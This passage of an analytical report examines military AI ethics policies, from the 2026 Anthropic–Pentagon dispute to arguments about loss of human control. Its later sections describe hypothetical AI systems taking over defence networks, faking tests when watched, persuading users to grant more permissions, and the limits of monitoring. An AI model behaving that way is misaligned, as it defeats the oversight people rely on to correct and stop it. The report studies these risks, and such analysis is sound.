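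The memorandum's effect depends largely on how officials turn it into contract terms. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government wants to be able to drop contractors more easily, and she was waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause". She also thought the memorandum was partly about the government's dependence on single suppliers. If the Pentagon can replace a model within a week, a company can gain little influence over how the Pentagon uses AI by threatening to leave.

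### The terms that rivals accepted

*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, the day that Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. Earlier that week, news outlets had reported that xAI, the developer of Grok, had accepted "all lawful uses" for classified work. Google's agreement followed in April. The full contracts are secret, so the table below relies on what OpenAI published and on press reports about xAI and Google.

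| Supplier | Permitted uses | Stated limits | What the supplier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Those in its usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | Object or end the contract, if it learns of a breach |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no directing of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Run its own safety software, keep cleared staff involved, end the contract after a breach |
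| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful decisions |
| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | No special power reported |

OpenAI's limits resemble Anthropic's, but the limit on weapons depends on the government's rules. If Directive 3000.09 allows a weapon to select targets without an operator, OpenAI's limit as published would probably allow it too. If the Pentagon relaxes the directive, the limit may loosen as well, unless the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. OpenAI strengthened the language on surveillance within days of the announcement, after public criticism.

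OpenAI has better technical means of enforcement than Anthropic had, because it planned to provide its models through the cloud and run safety software on them. It could in principle detect or block a forbidden use. NSPM-11 makes those means less certain, because a filter that blocked a lawful military request might count as degrading a system the forces depend on.

In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken over work that Anthropic was losing, so his remark is weak evidence about the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The ruling lists one outside brief for the Pentagon and 15 for Anthropic, including one from former service secretaries and retired officers.

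Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and the rivals' agreements soon gave it several on its classified networks. A limit that only one company adopts will not keep a capability from a customer that can buy it elsewhere. But the limit can still raise the customer's costs, and it may lead competitors to write similar words into their own contracts, as OpenAI and Google did.

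### The costs and the unseen cases

Before the March injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. If that estimate is roughly right, the loss would be at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement.

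In the earlier calculation of when compliance is profitable, a penalty pushed a developer towards following an ethics rule. Here the government penalised Anthropic for keeping one, so a rival that cared only about money would drop its limits. The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers. Liang reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision, but app subscriptions are unlikely to replace billions of dollars in lost business.

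Fear of punishment extended beyond what the measures prohibited. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. They also accepted that a contractor could use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon system. But after the September ruling, Law360's legal analysis *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

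The dispute also burdened the Pentagon, which had to plan the replacement of a model its forces were using in a war and spend months in two courts. Nobody has published the cost of the replacement or shown whether operations suffered.

The cases are poor evidence of how often limits work, because the public hears about a limit mainly when it fails or causes a dispute. Suppose 100 military contracts contain a supplier's limit, and three of them lead to public disputes. The public record would be the same whether customers respected the limit in the other 97 or ignored it without the supplier noticing, which is quite possible when the supplier can't see how customers use its AI.

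Companies can also apply their policies before any contract exists, by declining to bid or steering a sales team towards logistics work. Bowne's survey of AI firms did not count such refusals. The published record of the Anthropic cases also includes no request from the Pentagon for Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon or carry out mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's limits on these uses may have prevented such requests, or the Pentagon may never have planned to make them.

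## The argument that internal policies matter little beyond human control

When the Pentagon ordered its forces to remove Claude, people still decided which software ran on its computers. Every other way of enforcing an ethics policy also relies on human decisions, whether an official refuses to approve a weapon or a supplier closes an account. If an AI system escaped human control, those decisions might no longer affect it. A sceptic about ethics policies could therefore argue as follows:

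1. An ethics policy changes what an AI system does only through people who can inspect the system, correct it or switch it off.
2. When a system is beyond human control, people can no longer do any of these things effectively.
3. So an ethics policy cannot change what such a system does.
4. So internal ethics policies matter little.

The first three steps are sound, except that step 3 is true only of what people try to do after the system escapes. A policy may have shaped the system before then. For example, if a rule kept a model off the network that launches missiles, the model would still have to find a way onto that network after its operators lost control of it.

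Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. A ban on smoking in an ammunition store can't stop an explosion that has already begun, but it makes one less likely. Step 4 requires the further premise that ethics policies do not affect whether people lose control of AI, when they lose it, or how much damage follows.

The sceptic must also assume that loss of control is so likely, or so much worse than anything else, that the policies' other effects hardly matter. If the chance of losing control is one in ten, people will probably stay in charge of military AI, and it will still matter whether recognition software mistakes ambulances for lorries.

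### Who holds which part

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument about military ethics policies. Several writers accept parts of it but generally reject the further premise.

The oldest part of this argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. In a 1971 article, he added that the armed forces might control such a machine because they already owned much of the world's computing power, "but the servant can become the master".

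*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Good's warning in a long list of opinions that people cannot control advanced AI. In the quoted passage, Good gives no mechanism, does not mention rules or ethics, and assumes that the military would own the machine. Private companies, however, now train the most capable models.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, tries to prove that complete control is impossible. He describes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

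- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to a gym because exercise would do him good.

The passenger gives up more control at each stage, in return for a car that may understand his interests better. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four kinds guarantees both safety and control.

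His proof against explicit control uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine can obey only by disobeying it. This shows that no machine can obey every possible order, but it is a weak reason to expect a disaster. Soldiers can't obey that order either, and armies still control them well enough for most purposes. People can also cut off a machine's electricity whether or not it obeys orders.

Yampolskiy has a better argument from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved that the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Ashby had also shown that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. People supervising a far more intelligent machine might have neither a good model of it nor enough responses.

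A zookeeper, however, can control a tiger without understanding its mind, by limiting where it can go. Yampolskiy answers that restricted environments, trip wires and off switches are at best temporary measures against a superintelligent system. But temporary measures could still give people time, and an ethics policy can require them.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%, but he rejects the idea that earlier efforts are useless. He concludes in his paper that people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts" and should consider temporary or partial bans.

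The military theorist Ben Zweibelson applies similar worries to the armed forces in two essays for Marine Corps University Press. In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) he considers what would happen if an AI became a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of a civilisation. He writes that "the tool would become superior to the operator" and could choose ends that its makers never intended. He also complains that the Pentagon excels at fielding prototypes but lacks deeper discussion of ethics.

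In his later essay, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Zweibelson argues that conventional military frameworks can't contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for AI far more capable than people. He illustrates the danger with two invented stories.

In one story, Western governments adopt a policy that no AGI may harm a human being. By 2030, the American system is asking for control of all the country's defences to hold off its Chinese rival. It takes control, and within 12 hours the Chinese system attacks. The two systems destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, setting humanity back to the seventeenth century. Neither system harms anyone directly, so both arguably comply with the policy. The fault lies partly in the policy, which didn't forbid destroying the systems people need to survive.

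In the other story, the leaders of 27 countries swear that only humans have authority over major decisions in a new AI defence network. A week later, its operators are locked out. Zweibelson does not explain how the system gained the power to do this or whether anyone tested it first. The story shows that a promise of human control can fail, but it gives no reason to think that testing before deployment would have failed too.

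Zweibelson calls for action before such a system exists. He wants Western governments to protect sensitive AI technology and restrict exports of advanced chips. He also takes seriously a proposal to have weaker but more trusted AI models monitor stronger ones. These are mostly government measures against rivals and thieves, not ethics policies, but they would be pointless if nothing done beforehand could affect the outcome.

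### Goertzel's more hopeful account

In *Dialoguing with the US Military on the Ethics of Battlebots*, Goertzel (2009) describes speaking at a meeting about armed robots, where about half the audience were uniformed officers. He is an AI researcher who hopes to build superhuman AI. He found the audience serious about the ethical problems and willing to hear a wide range of opinions, including his own.

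A fighter pilot told Goertzel that pilots have to memorise hundreds of rules of engagement before a flight, and that the rules change often. Nobody can recall them all in combat, so pilots rely partly on intuition. The pilot concluded that AI could not make such judgments. Goertzel thought AI might eventually make them better than pilots do, because it could remember every rule and learn from experience. He expected machines, "if they're built correctly", to one day be more ethical than people by people's own standards.

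If Goertzel is right, losing control of a machine need not be a disaster, because the machine might behave well without supervision. An ethics policy that influenced how engineers built it could then matter even after they lost the power to correct it. But he gives no test for telling a machine that has good values from one that only appears to have them.

Goertzel was less hopeful about a ban on machines that make lethal decisions, which another speaker had proposed. A rule might stop a robot from deciding to kill but let it decide to enter a place where killing was the only rational choice. Rival countries would also refuse to open their robots' software for inspection. Audience members worried that other countries would pull ahead if the United States held back. Goertzel admitted that he did not "have a great gut feeling about superintelligent battlebots", and hoped someone would create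 benevolent AI before such weapons became common.

### What policies can do beforehand

An ethics policy can affect loss of control by limiting what engineers build and what they connect it to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, recommend this approach because researchers still know little about which abilities or tendencies in an AI system would lead to loss of control. Officials already understand where people use the system, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do, so they can regulate those instead. Stix and colleagues give military use as an example of a setting that may be "high-stakes".

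Suppose an army wants an AI agent to reorder spare parts. The agent needs to read stock levels and draft orders, but it doesn't need to send an order without a clerk's approval, install software or connect to a weapons network. If it later began to pursue goals of its own, it would start with only the access it needed for ordering parts and would have to gain any other access. An ethics policy could require these limits years before anyone knew whether the agent was dangerous.

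The Pentagon's "governable" principle is already a control requirement, since it calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. If the parts agent kept working after testers told it to stop mid-task, the Pentagon could not field it without breaching this principle. The principle therefore applies before control is lost, when the sceptic's argument requires it to have no effect.

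This reply depends on whether the test works. Zweibelson quotes the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that nobody knows when an AI will realise it has a reason to fake a test. A capable agent might stop whenever it suspected testers were watching. The principle also can't help if project offices leave it out of their requirements, as some in GAO's survey may have done.

Stix and colleagues are not confident that limits on access will hold forever. A future system might persuade poorly informed users to give it more permissions. Even if engineers could give AI the right goals, an ordinary malfunction could still cause a disaster once the system had enough power. They think it "highly unlikely" that society will never face such a threat, and want governments to keep the danger in check indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

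An ethics policy may therefore only delay loss of control. Delay is still valuable, though much less so if researchers do not use the time to improve their methods. The sceptic also assumes, however, that policies do not affect the timing at all.

### Degrees of control

In the four-step argument, loss of control is a single point that a system passes. Recent definitions, several of which Stix and colleagues compare, differ on where that point is, or whether there is one. The definition in the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by AI safety experts, covers only AI that operates outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill introduced the same year by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control much more broadly, to include any AI system that acts against its operators' instructions.

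Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines people as being in control if they can set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. For this they need four things: the freedom to change their goals; a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and subordinates or tools whose goals fit their own. AI far below superintelligence could disrupt any of these, so by this definition people can lose control without any machine gaining it.

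Three invented cases show how much the definitions differ.

| Definition | A drone ignores a recall order for ten minutes, then lands | An AI agent cripples military supplies for three weeks and does billions of dollars of damage | Nobody can ever stop a system, and humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | No | Only if there was no clear way to regain control | Yes |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Probably | Yes | Yes |
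| Stix and colleagues | Deviation only | Bounded | Strict |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, over one flight | Yes, over supplies | Yes, over everything |

After the first case, a commander could ground all other drones of the same model. After the second, officials could ban similar agents from supply networks. In both cases, the policy would have failed to control one system but would still govern the rest, and the failure might make people enforce it more strictly. Only the third case fits the sceptic's argument completely.

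The term "loss of control" can also mislead people who read military documents. Stix and colleagues found that in the defence sector it can mean an enemy taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon, the theft of information, or a mishap in air combat. A Pentagon rule against loss of control might therefore concern hackers rather than an AI system that acts on its own.

### Competition, speed and reach

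Defenders of the further premise could accept all this and still doubt that policies will have much effect in practice. They could first cite the defence analysts Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, quoted by Zweibelson, who argue that if one side uses AI to make decisions faster, the other will feel pressure to do the same. An army that keeps a slow human check may fear losing to one that removed it, so officials are likely to drop a safeguard in a crisis, when it is most useful.

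Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 claims that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That is reasonable for many uses of AI. If a program misjudges how many tyres a base needs, someone can correct it next week, and a year's delay might do more harm than the mistakes. The claim is much weaker for a failure that nobody can correct. The strategy applies the same rule to both and does not estimate either risk.

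Speed also helps a country only if it can control what it builds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless they first find more reliable ways to align it. If he is right, a country that reached superintelligence first by skipping that work would not keep its advantage. Zweibelson would prefer a lead of one or two years to one of a few months, because the longer lead would leave time to reduce the risk.

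Policies can also take too long to carry out. Zweibelson suggests that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take less than a year, while the Pentagon's Pathway was little more than half finished after almost four years. A policy that slow would have to be in place before that step began.

The best argument for the further premise may be that a military policy does not cover most of the relevant work. Companies develop the leading models largely for civilian customers, and a company could lose control of a model before the military used it. The Pentagon's principles apply to AI that the department develops or uses, and foreign governments can ignore them. A supplier's own policy also covers its research, but the Pentagon can replace a supplier whose limits it dislikes.

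These counter-arguments show that a policy may have little effect, but not that it has none. For example, a large military customer could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not let independent testers examine it. The developer would probably not build a separate, less carefully tested model for everyone else.

### What a half-obeyed policy is worth

An invented calculation shows how small the effect might be. Suppose that there is a 10% risk of losing control of AI permanently. An ethics policy covers 20% of the development that creates this risk. Developers obey the policy half the time, and it removes the risk completely whenever they obey. The remaining risk is

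10% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 1) = 9%

The policy lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, which is still alarming. But if losing control would kill all eight billion people alive, that one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so it seems wrong to say that the policy matters little.

The result changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Developers always obey the policy | 8% |
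| The policy covers 80% of the development | 6% |
| The policy removes only half the risk when developers obey | 9.5% |
| The development it covers creates half of all the risk | 7.5% |
| The policy makes other developers' work 12.5% riskier | 10% |

The last row illustrates the competition argument. The 80% of development outside the policy initially creates eight points of risk. If rivals cut corners to overtake the careful developers and raise that risk to nine points, the policy's whole benefit disappears. Any larger increase would make the policy harmful. Rivals might also copy the careful developers' methods, which would lower the total risk further.

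The row above it matters especially for armed forces, which might do only a small part of all AI development but give their systems unusually dangerous powers, such as access to weapons. Counting projects or spending would then understate how much of the risk a military policy could affect.

The further premise is true only if at least one of the numbers being multiplied is close to zero, or if some harmful side effect cancels the benefit. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The audits give reason to doubt that the Pentagon carries out its policies consistently, but they do not show that its staff never follow them. There is even less evidence about how much a policy would reduce the risk if everyone followed it.

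### What officials and evaluators think

Estimates of the overall risk are little better than guesses. Axios reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, while the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 people who work on national security. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, dozens of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control of AI. "Dozens" means at least 24 people, or about 22% of the respondents, and could mean many more.

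Many of the 111 respondents were well placed to know how government officials think. DiMolfetta reports that nearly half serve or have served in the Defense Department, and that the respondents included former undersecretaries and retired generals or admirals. The Institute for Security and Technology also counts academics and technical experts among them.

The respondents were also atypical, since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who choose that work may worry about AI more than their colleagues do, or may have a professional interest in promoting it. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. That is a reason to look closely at the questions, though it doesn't make the answers wrong.

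The wording matters a lot. The headline gives no date, and a 10% chance of losing control within five years is much more urgent than a 10% chance by 2100. Respondents using Hawley and Blumenthal's definition would also give a higher number than those thinking of human extinction.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) announced that most respondents put the danger of a catastrophe caused by AI "at or above their tolerance" for staying in the race to lead the world in AI. This combines people who thought the risk was just acceptable with people who thought it was too high. If 30% were at their limit and 25% were above it, the sentence would be true, but only a quarter would consider the present course too dangerous. (Those two percentages are invented.)

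The survey is therefore good evidence that some experienced national security professionals take loss of control seriously. But their jobs give them no special means of predicting it, so their views are weak evidence of how likely it is.

Evidence about actual AI systems is more reassuring in the short term. According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. Experts published it in February, before the release of the strongest models now in use.

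In October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

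METR based its judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

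A model that is safe mainly because it cannot do great harm becomes less safe as it improves, unless the safeguards improve too. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Both points suggest that a policy on testing or access would do more good now than after several more generations of models.

METR studied one company's models and did not examine how armed forces use them. Its review is still a useful example of a check made before control is lost, because outsiders tested a developer's safety claim and published their disagreement with parts of it. No comparable public review of the Pentagon's most capable AI appears to exist.

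### Plans in Congress, Washington and Beijing

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for AI more capable than today's. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee has to propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks. Its remit includes AI that could match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and rival countries' efforts to build it. A report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027.

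The section clearly requires the Pentagon to think ahead, and Congress can check whether the report arrives. But the section does not forbid any system or require the Pentagon to delay one. The committee could satisfy the order to produce a plan by recommending strict tests of whether people can shut down advanced AI, or by concentrating on acquiring that AI before China does.

No American plan can bind China, so part of the competition problem needs an agreement between the two governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

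Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), that agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, the White House published a narrower commitment from November 2024, in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

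"Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that a general switches on a system that then fights for a month. "Under human control" is stronger, but the Chinese account did not define it. Neither government has announced a way to inspect the other's military software, and the lack of one was Goertzel's objection to a ban in 2009. Until they do, each side must decide how cautious to remain without knowing whether the other is keeping its promise.
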